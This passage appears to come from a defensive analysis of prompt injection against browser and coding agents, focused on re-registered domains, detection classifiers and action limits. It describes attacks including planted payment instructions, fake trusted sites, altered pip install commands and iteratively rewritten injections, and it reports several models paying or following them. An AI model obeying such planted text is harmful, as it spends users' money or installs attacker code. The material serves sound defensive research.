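*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) proposes a stricter version. The isolated model can return only an answer of a type declared in advance, such as a number, and the software rejects anything else. A malicious page could still give the wrong price for a laptop, but it could not add "now email the receipt to this address". The method suits comparisons and form-filling better than coding, because install commands are free text.

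Classifiers instead look for signs of planted instructions. *BrowseSafe* (2025) tested them on 14,719 realistic web pages. Soroko (2026), in *The Agentic Trap*, reports that adding three harmless but distracting pieces of text to a page often made detection much less accurate.

Its successor, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is larger and uses mostly real attacks. The researchers collected pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's own classifier had flagged about 603,000 of them, and the researchers added others that matched suspicious phrases. Three language models then judged each page twice, and the researchers kept the 58,036 pages that received at least four of the six votes. At most about one in ten of the pages flagged by the classifier met this standard.

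After further checks, Chen and colleagues had 38,675 pairs of pages, 32,187 of them with instructions found on live websites. The pages in each pair are identical except that only one contains the planted instruction, so a detector cannot score well by learning that attacks tend to appear on pages about certain topics.

The table shows results for HTML pages. The detection rates are calculated from the published accuracy and false positive rates, which is possible because half the test pages contained attacks.

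| Detector | Attacks detected | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 80% | 4.0% |

The researchers trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model, for this task on 29,500 of the pairs. The test pages came from the same collection, which gives BrowseSafe-Guard an advantage over the general models and may overstate how well it would handle unfamiliar attacks. Its false positive rate rose to 7.4% when the researchers converted the pages to Markdown, a plain-text format.

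False alarms matter because most pages are harmless. If one page in 1,000 contained a planted instruction, the HTML results imply that about one in 15 of the pages BrowseSafe-Guard flagged would be a real attack, compared with about one in 150 for GPT-6 Astra. An agent that discarded every page GPT-6 Astra flagged would lose a lot of useful material.

Chen and colleagues' results also support making screening a separate step. They gave 15 models ordinary tasks on the attacked pages and checked whether each model followed the planted instruction. In 74% of the cases where a model did, the same model had flagged that page when asked only to look for attacks. A separate check could therefore have stopped many of these failures.

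A page on an expired domain may contain nothing that looks like an attack on a language model. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that classifiers usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognising one can be as hard as recognising a lie. For example, a tutorial normally tells its readers what to type, so if an attacker changes only the address in a download command, a classifier would need to know that the address was wrong to detect the attack.

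### Zscaler's test on live malicious sites

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler reports testing agents against two malicious sites it had found on the web. The operators of the first site disguised it as documentation for a Python library called requests-secure-v2 and filled it with keywords so that it would appear in searches about installation problems. They used hidden text and machine-readable labels to tell agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key. The site accepted cards or cryptocurrency and showed human visitors the same payment options.

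Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, put it in a sandbox with no real money, and ran it with 26 language models. Four made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler set no spending limit because it wanted to measure the greatest possible exposure. A rule requiring the user's approval for purchases could have stopped all four payments.

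The second site, debank.auction, imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told models to treat it as the official site. Zscaler asked the same 26 models which sites were trustworthy, with different amounts of other material:

| Material given to the models | Models that accepted the fake site |
|---|---|
| The fake site and the official one | None |
| The fake site and other web pages, without the official address | GPT-5.4 |
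| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

An agent often has less to compare a page with when the page's domain has expired and been re-registered. The fake DeBank site had a different address from the real one, whereas a re-registered tutorial site has its original address and may have no official replacement. The agent could compare the page with an archived copy, which would reveal an altered command. But an honest new owner would also have changed the page, so a difference alone would not show that the page is malicious.

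Zscaler does not say how many times it ran each model, so a model that resisted could still fail on another attempt. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an incident entry dated 3 July, says in its AI-generated summary that the two campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's account does not establish this. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, possibly from earlier attacks.

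### Limiting what a doubtful page can cause

OpenAI describes an attack as needing both a source and a sink. The source is a way to influence the agent, such as a web page, and the sink is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending data to a third party. Software can let the agent read a doubtful page and still prevent that page from leading to a dangerous action, even if nobody recognises the attack.

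The table gives one possible set of rules.

| Next action | Domain with no sign of a new holder | Domain with a new or suspected new holder |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the page for the user | Allow | Allow, and mention the change |
| Run a command from the page | Ask the user, or use a sandbox | Block unless an independent source confirms the command |
| Buy something | Ask the user | Block |
| Send private data to the site | Allow if the user requested it | Block until the user confirms the recipient |

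Existing products treat some actions more strictly than reading. According to Parker, Chrome's agent is meant to pause for the user before a purchase, payment or message, and it needs permission before signing in to a site with a saved password. Claude Code's manual mode asks before running commands that could change the computer, while in its automatic mode a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. These limits depend mainly on the type of action, so they may treat a command from a software library's own website the same as one from a re-registered blog.

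Research systems also track where the influence came from. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, describe one for browser agents:

1. The user lists trusted sites. The software treats everything from any other site as untrusted.
2. Before the main model sees a page, the software replaces untrusted text with a label such as "var_2".
3. The main model can ask an isolated model, which has no tools, to process the hidden text. The software hides the result too.
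4. If the main model asks to see the text itself, the software marks the whole session as untrusted. From then on, clicks and forms on trusted sites need the user's approval.

SPIDES was tested on 28 linked websites with 56 tasks and 56 attacks, under the worst-case assumption that the attacker controls everything a model writes after reading untrusted text. It blocked every attack and completed between 67% and 86% of the tasks, depending on the model. Between 4.6% and 6.8% of attacks succeeded against the masking system that returns typed answers, since even a number can lead an agent to the wrong choice. All the test sites had correct labels showing which text to trust, but few real sites have such labels.

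SPIDES is vulnerable to expired domains through its list of trusted sites. Zverev and colleagues suggest initially filling this list from public reputation databases, which could still include expired domains. The owners of trusted sites label their own content, and SPIDES treats anything they leave unlabelled as trusted. An attacker who bought a listed domain could therefore publish a malicious command as trusted text, and the guarantee would not apply.

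Other systems make similar assumptions. INTACT, presented in *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026), shows the model one part of a page at a time so that an advertisement cannot influence what the agent does with the checkout button. Only 12.8% of attacks got past its planning stage, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary agent, and those could at most produce a request for the user's consent. But INTACT assumes that the site's owner is honest. *Prismata* (2026) removes content the task does not need and makes reviews and other outside material read-only. It sorts content by whether the site's developer or somebody else wrote it, but on a re-registered site the developer may be the attacker.

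These systems could protect against expired domains if they also checked for a change of owner and, as Lever and colleagues recommend for firewalls, suspended trust until someone reviewed the site. The agent could keep reading the site in the meantime.

### An install command on a re-registered tutorial site

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failed installation of a Python library. A search returns a tutorial site that ran for ten years before its domain expired. An attacker registered the domain three weeks ago, restored the old page from an archive, and changed one line. The install command now makes pip, Python's package installer, look for packages on the attacker's server as well as on PyPI. If both offer the package, pip installs the one with the higher version number, and the attacker can set theirs to 99.

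The four questions give different answers:

1. **Task:** The page explains how to install the library, so it fits.
2. **Link origin:** The link came from a search, and the page has had the same public address for years. It passes both Anthropic's rule and OpenAI's check.
3. **Content:** The page has no hidden text and does not mention AI. A classifier would probably let it through, and a summary would include the command.
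4. **Action:** The command would download code from an unfamiliar server and run it with the user's permissions. Because the domain has a new creation date, the software blocks the command until another source confirms it.

The agent can still use the tutorial's explanation. It could find the library's official page, take the package name from there and install it only from PyPI. If it can't find an official page, it could show the user the command and explain that the site recently changed owners, which gives the user more information than a bare request for approval.

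Without a rule of this kind, many agents would probably run the command. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested nine combinations of a model and the coding program around it, with harmful setup instructions hidden in project files. The agents nearly always caught obvious misspellings such as "tranformers". When the instructions added an outside server, three combinations refused in all ten runs, and the other six never refused.

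The surrounding program mattered as much as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the outside server every time in GitHub's Copilot CLI and never in Claude Code. When the server was on the user's own machine, Claude Opus 4.8 caught all 10 attempts in Claude Code but only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model that is safe in one program will be safe in another.

The test used files that came with a project, and agents might be more suspicious of a stranger's website. All nine combinations refused to install a package suggested by an error message, so they do not trust every source equally. But *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) found that agents treat setup documentation as trusted guidance and follow links in it without asking, and a tutorial is more like documentation than an error message is.

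Bagmar and Saraf recommend automatically checking each package's name, source and version before installation. The source check would catch the extra server in this example even if nobody knew that the domain had a new owner. The name check matters too, because an attacker could instead upload a package to PyPI under a plausible name. Cursor, another coding program, installed an imitation package in 28 of 30 runs, such as "azurecore" instead of "azure-core".

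### Objections and replies

Attackers can rewrite their instructions until a model obeys them. Chen and colleagues tested this on seven models, allowing up to 64 attempts per task and using the results of each failed attempt to improve the next. The original instructions succeeded on at most 4% of tasks, while the rewritten ones succeeded on 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. An attacker could do the same in private with any publicly available model, then put the most successful instructions on an expired domain.

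This is a strong objection to relying on screening but a weaker one to limiting actions, because a rule that blocks all commands from a doubtful page works even if the page has fooled the model. But such limits cannot prevent false answers, so an agent that only reads a page could still tell its user that a dangerous package is safe.

A second objection is that judging context takes too much money, time and attention. In Chen and colleagues' test, screening 1,000 pages cost between $19 and $181 with the leading general models, and about $0.18 with BrowseSafe-Guard, which is cheap enough to use on every page. Chrome runs its classifier at the same time as its main model, which should reduce the delay. Saving users' attention is harder, but software can help by checking ownership only when a page is about to influence a command, a purchase or the release of private data.

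Cloaking can make a page differ from one visit to the next, so the screening model should examine the copy that the agent will read, without visiting the site again. Anthropic's fetch tool can also return a stored copy of a page, so developers who compare versions need to know when the tool retrieved each one.

Checking the page is not enough if the agent later runs a command that downloads a script, because the server could send a clean script for inspection and a malicious one a few seconds later. To prevent this, the software has to save the script, check the saved file and run that same file, without letting it download unchecked code.

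## Lists, scores and context compared on the same cases

An attack can pass one kind of check and fail another, as the re-registered tutorial site did. The differences are easier to see when four methods face the same six cases:

1. A domain on a company's allow list has lapsed, and an attacker has registered it to receive stolen data, as in ForcedLeak.
2. An attacker has bought a lapsed help site that still ranks in search, restored the old page and changed one install command.
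3. A bakery has bought an accountancy firm's expired domain.
4. A small software project has put its documentation on a domain it registered last week.
5. A page on GitHub contains instructions planted for agents.
6. A page elsewhere shows such instructions only to agents. Its domain has had the same owner for three years.

The allow list dates from last year. The reputation score uses a domain's whole history. The ownership-aware score discards evidence from before a new creation date and treats the new owner as unproven. The contextual filter screens the copy of the page that the agent reads and restricts risky actions. It does not check ownership here, so the table shows its effect alone. Nobody has published a test of these methods on the same cases, so the outcomes are inferences from how the methods work.

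| Case | Allow list | Reputation score | Ownership-aware score | Contextual filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lapsed domain on the list | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it | Probably stops the theft |
| 2. Lapsed help site | Blocks it | Misses it | Catches it | Leaves it to the user |
| 3. Honest buyer | Shuts it out | Allows it | May shut it out at first | Allows it |
| 4. New honest site | Shuts it out | Often shuts it out | Often shuts it out | Allows it |
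| 5. Hostile text on GitHub | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Often catches it |
| 6. Cloaked page | Blocks it | Misses it | Misses it | Often catches it |

The allow list blocks the help site and the cloaked page only because they aren't on it, so it would also block an honest tutorial in the same search results. A deny list would probably let the agent read both honest sites, but it would miss all four attacks unless somebody had already reported them.

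The ordinary score is correct for the bakery, but it is based on the accountancy firm's record, just as the attackers' scores in the first two cases are based on their predecessors' records. *DomainDynamics* gives two real examples from VirusTotal. Some engines still rated one domain malicious after it had changed hands and stopped working. Most engines rated another domain clean, although someone had dropcaught it and was using it for attacks. The paper compares this to judging a new restaurant by reviews of one that has closed.

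The ownership-aware score may block the bakery, depending on how risky the developer assumes re-registered domains to be. But blocking re-registered domains would also protect the accountancy firm's former clients. If a user asks an agent to send tax documents to the firm's old address, the ordinary score and the contextual filter would both allow it. The allow list would prevent it, but only because the domain is not on the list.

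On the help site, the contextual filter prompts the user for approval before the command runs. The user may well approve it, because the command looks plausible and the site has a good reputation.

Cloaking defeats any score that relies on scanning the page. DomainDynamics therefore ignores page content and uses registration, DNS and certificate records, which a website cannot vary from one visitor to the next. But those records help only if they look suspicious, and they may not if the domain has had the same owner for three years.

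As with a hacked site, a domain score low enough to block the GitHub page would block everything else on GitHub. The developers of the Falcon language model had the same problem when they filtered web pages with a list of 4.6 million addresses. According to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), fewer than 100 domains were on the list by mistake, but they included blogging platforms with thousands of pages and so accounted for a significant share of what the list removed.

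### How often a flag is right

A flag's reliability depends on the base rate as well as on the detector. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then:

share of flags that are right = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

In tests, EchoLoc caught 95% of malicious sites and wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless ones. The table applies these figures to two base rates. Muzammil and colleagues found a rate of 13.9% among re-registered domains, and the WebSec Benchmark's 1,026 exposures in about 282,000 search results imply a rate of 0.36%.

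| Per 100,000 examined | Re-registered domains | Search results |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 13,900 | 360 |
| Malicious and flagged | 13,205 | 342 |
| Harmless but flagged | 861 | 996 |
| Share of flags that are right | 94% | 26% |

The two base rates come from different populations. The first covers domains that had expired, been re-registered and received lookups from Infoblox's corporate customers. Most of the newly found malicious ones were gambling sites. The second covers results of programming searches, where one page can appear many times and "malicious" includes content that is only risky. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a re-registered domain is 39 times as dangerous as a search result. No one has tested EchoLoc on search results either.

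The 26% figure also depends on rounding. A false positive rate that rounds to 1% could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, so the share of flags that are correct could be anywhere from 41% down to 19%. For 94% of its flags in search results to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 4,500 harmless results.

DomainDynamics shows how much the choice of test set can inflate a detector's results. It detected 82.58% of malicious names before their use in an attack, with a false positive rate of 0.41%, and 99.87% of its flags were correct. But the harmless names in the test all came from the 10,000 most popular domains, and the figures imply that there were nearly four malicious names for every harmless one. If only 0.36% of names were malicious, about 42% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

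A field trial in the same paper also gave a lower figure. The researchers ran the system on about 59 million newly seen or newly registered names, then spent a month following a random 100,000 of those it flagged. Three separate checks confirmed at most 25% of them as malicious. Some of the others were probably malicious too, since the crawler opened only home pages and VirusTotal misses many malicious domains.

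### Blocking, warning or restricting

Blocking flagged search results can be justified even when only one flag in four is correct. An agent that blocked them all would lose only 1% of the harmless results, and could often find the same information elsewhere. The owners of the 996 harmless results it blocked would bear most of the harm.

Warnings work less well for such flags, because people may start to ignore them after finding that three out of four are false. Having an expert check each flag would be slow. *MANTIS* (2025), a study of another detector, reports that an expert needed two to three minutes per domain, even with screenshots and past records already collected. At that speed, checking the 1,338 flags in the search example would take 45 to 67 hours.

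When a harmless site is wrongly flagged, restricting what the agent may do after reading the page does less harm than blocking the page. The user loses some convenience, but the site's owner doesn't lose a reader.

Chrome now varies its warnings in a similar way. On 20 October 2026 Google announced a milder warning for sites that resemble known scams, and kept the full-page red warning for sites it is confident are scams. Rijo (2026), in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*, reports that the milder warning lets Google flag more sites. A developer could likewise block pages confidently judged unsafe and give the agent read-only access to doubtful ones.

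### How much lists and vendors disagree

These calculations assume that the malicious sites are known, but security companies often disagree about which sites are malicious. In *A New Dataset and Methodology for Malicious URL Classification*, Schvartzman, Sarussi and colleagues (2025) studied web addresses flagged by at least one of VirusTotal's more than 70 vendors. Nine or more vendors agreed on only about 1% of them, and a majority vote would have classified every address as harmless. The ten best vendors each flagged between 14% and 42% of the addresses.

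In *Dismantling Common Internet Services for Ad-Malware Detection* (2024), at least one VirusTotal partner flagged 94,662 of 1.07 million domains, or 8.8%. All the partners agreed on 141, though one partner with no data on a domain is enough to prevent agreement. DNS services that filter out dangerous sites flagged only 0.47% of the domains, so the choice of service can change the number of blocked domains almost twentyfold.

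Free blocklists overlap very little. Plonka, Palacio and Perouli (2025), in *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?*, compared three lists that are meant to contain only threats and found 665 names on all three. They then checked the lists against a week of lookups from a network that serves research and educational institutions. The lists matched 27, 236 and 2,907 of the 1.79 million different names that users looked up, and no name matched all three. One list blocked a frequently used domain that another list's curator had deliberately kept open.

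Some of this disagreement reflects different aims. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 records of agent skills. VirusTotal flagged 7.75% of the records, and SkillSpector flagged 48.7%. The three scanners' alarms overlapped little because each inspected something different, so an alarm from only one of them may still be correct.

Lists also miss malicious domains. EchoLoc counted 9,171 re-registered domains as malicious. Infoblox's existing threat records contained 5,330 of them and lacked the other 42%.

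Some lists are also slow to add domains. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that the phishing list kept by the industry group APWG had a median detection time of 42.4 days, presumably counted from registration. Another list, Phishing.Database, typically added the same domains 64.4 days after APWG's did. Some of the 42.4 days may have passed before any phishing began, but *DarkDNS* cites a 2020 study in which the average phishing campaign reached its last victim within 21 hours.

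### Honest owners and small sites

A new site has no history to offset a suspicious creation date. ICANN's *Emerging DNS Abuse Trends and Mitigation Strategies* (2026) reports 100.8 million newly observed domains in 2025, about 25% of them malicious or suspicious. A rule that blocked every new domain would therefore be wrong about three times in four, and more often if some of the suspicious ones were harmless.

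Low traffic is also a poor reason to distrust a site. *DomainHarvester* (2024) describes a way to find trustworthy sites that few people visit. Its two lists contained 13,640 and 15,601 domains, and VirusTotal's engines flagged fewer domains on either list than among the 10,000 most popular sites. Because the method selects for trustworthiness, the result is weak evidence about small sites in general, but it shows that trustworthiness can be judged on evidence other than popularity.

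Mistakes can harm small publishers. From 4 August 2026, Google wrongly flagged hundreds of sites on Blogger, its free publishing service, as malware. *Google Restores Blogger Sites After Malware False Positives* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that some owners found their blogs locked, hidden or deleted. TechRadar's *Google Blogger locks out thousands of users after malware false positive* reports that Google admitted a bug and promised a fix, while affected owners were left to request reviews. Well-known sites can also be flagged by mistake. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware* describes how Defender flagged links to Google itself. So many people use Google that somebody will report such a mistake at once, but one about a village bakery's site may last for months.

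Owners have some ways to appeal. *Fixing a "suspicious link" warning in Gmail*, a help page from the newsletter service Buttondown, directs them to Google's form for reporting a wrong verdict. Rijo found no published threshold for Chrome's new, milder warnings and no explanation of how Google would review a mistake.

An appeal to one company may not be enough. Wes (2026), in *[GAME THEORY] Who Pays to Clear a Phishing Warning?*, points out that a browser warning and an employer's own block can change independently. Clearing one may therefore leave the other in place. Dozens of vendors issue verdicts, so the owner first has to find out which one flagged the site. Agents make this harder, because an agent that skips a site shows no warning that a customer could mention to the owner.

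Easier appeals would also help criminals. Wes reports that Infoblox found a service offering to monitor domains' reputations and get warnings removed, at advertised prices starting around $80 per domain a month. Nobody has shown that the service works, but a reviewer who sees only the harmless version of a cloaked page could clear it by mistake.

### Upkeep, speed and explanations

An allow list costs almost nothing to run, but somebody has to keep reviewing it. DomainDynamics needs histories of registrations, DNS records and certificates. Its developers took these from commercial databases and recommend updating them daily.

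Speed matters more in a browser than for most agents. Schvartzman and colleagues argue that a check should take less than 10 milliseconds per address, because a popular page typically triggers 50 requests and most people don't notice a delay below half a second. DomainDynamics took 0.73 seconds per name on an ordinary computer. Fifty checks in a row would delay a page by about 36 seconds, but an agent that opened three sites would wait about two seconds.

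A list either includes a name or doesn't, but Plonka and colleagues complain that blocklists and commercial products rarely make it easy to see why a name is included. DomainDynamics reports which features raised or lowered each score most, so a reviewer could notice when a good score depends on the old owner's records.

The agent also needs to know when a site has been blocked. In *SAC127* (Aaron, 2026), ICANN's security committee warns that people can mistake a DNS block for an outage, and recommends that DNS servers return an error code that identifies the block. Without that code, an agent might tell its user that the site no longer exists.

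### Gaming and privacy

Attackers can game each method. They can buy a name that is already on an allow list, rewrite planted instructions until a screening model accepts them, or, against a score, wait before abusing the domain. One attacker in the DomainDynamics study took over a domain with more than ten years of legitimate use and left it idle for about a year before abusing it. An ownership-aware score that ignored ownership changes more than six months old would have treated that attacker as an established owner.

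An allow list on the company's own proxy reveals nothing to outsiders, but a scoring service that receives each query lets its provider see what the agent visits. Muzammil and colleagues could report that 195 organisations had looked up codinggear.blog because Infoblox answers those organisations' DNS lookups. They used only aggregated and anonymised data, but Infoblox still had to receive the original queries.

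Sending a full web address reveals more than sending only the domain, since the address can contain search terms or, as in ForcedLeak, customers' email addresses. Page checks reveal even more. Chrome's new scam detection runs on Google's servers instead of the user's device, so Google can receive some of the page's text from users who have turned on the stronger protection. A company could reduce the exposure by querying only domain names or by downloading a copy of the scores, but the copy goes out of date. In contextual filtering, the screening model reads the whole page and perhaps the task, which adds little exposure if the company running that model already runs the agent's main model.

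### Combining methods

In the table, the ownership-aware score catches the two lapsed domains, and the contextual filter often catches the two pages with planted instructions, so covering all four attacks requires both. If a poor score restricted the agent instead of blocking the site, the agent could still read the bakery's opening hours and the new project's documentation.

LiMS, So and colleagues' system for websites, blocks an address if it fails any active policy. Combining checks this way catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. Seven independent checks that each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sites would together flag about 6.8% of them (1 − 0.99^7).

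Software can avoid much of this by using one check to decide when to run another. For example, an agent could run a page classifier only on domains that appear to have a new owner. If 13.9% of those domains were malicious, 94% of the classifier's flags would be correct, compared with 26% across all search results. However, nobody has measured the base rate among re-registered domains in search results, and the classifier would not check the GitHub page or the cloaked page.

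Layers also help much less when they share the same stale data. Three layers that each miss 20% of attacks would together let through only 0.8% if their misses were independent, but 20% if they all missed the same attacks. Expired domains are closer to the second case. The allow list, search rank, old links and clean scans may all describe the previous owner, so their agreement should not be counted as four separate pieces of evidence.

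Training data can create the same dependence. Schvartzman and colleagues label their training examples using VirusTotal's verdicts, so a model trained on them may repeat the vendors' mistakes. Checking that model's verdicts against VirusTotal would then add little.

The objection is a reason to choose layers that use different evidence, such as the registry's creation date, the page as the agent received it and the action the agent is about to take. Even these can fail together to some extent, because a private sale like that of polyfill.io leaves the creation date unchanged and the new owner may keep the page clean for months. A rule that the agent must confirm a command with an independent source before running it would still offer some protection, because it applies whether or not anyone has noticed the sale.
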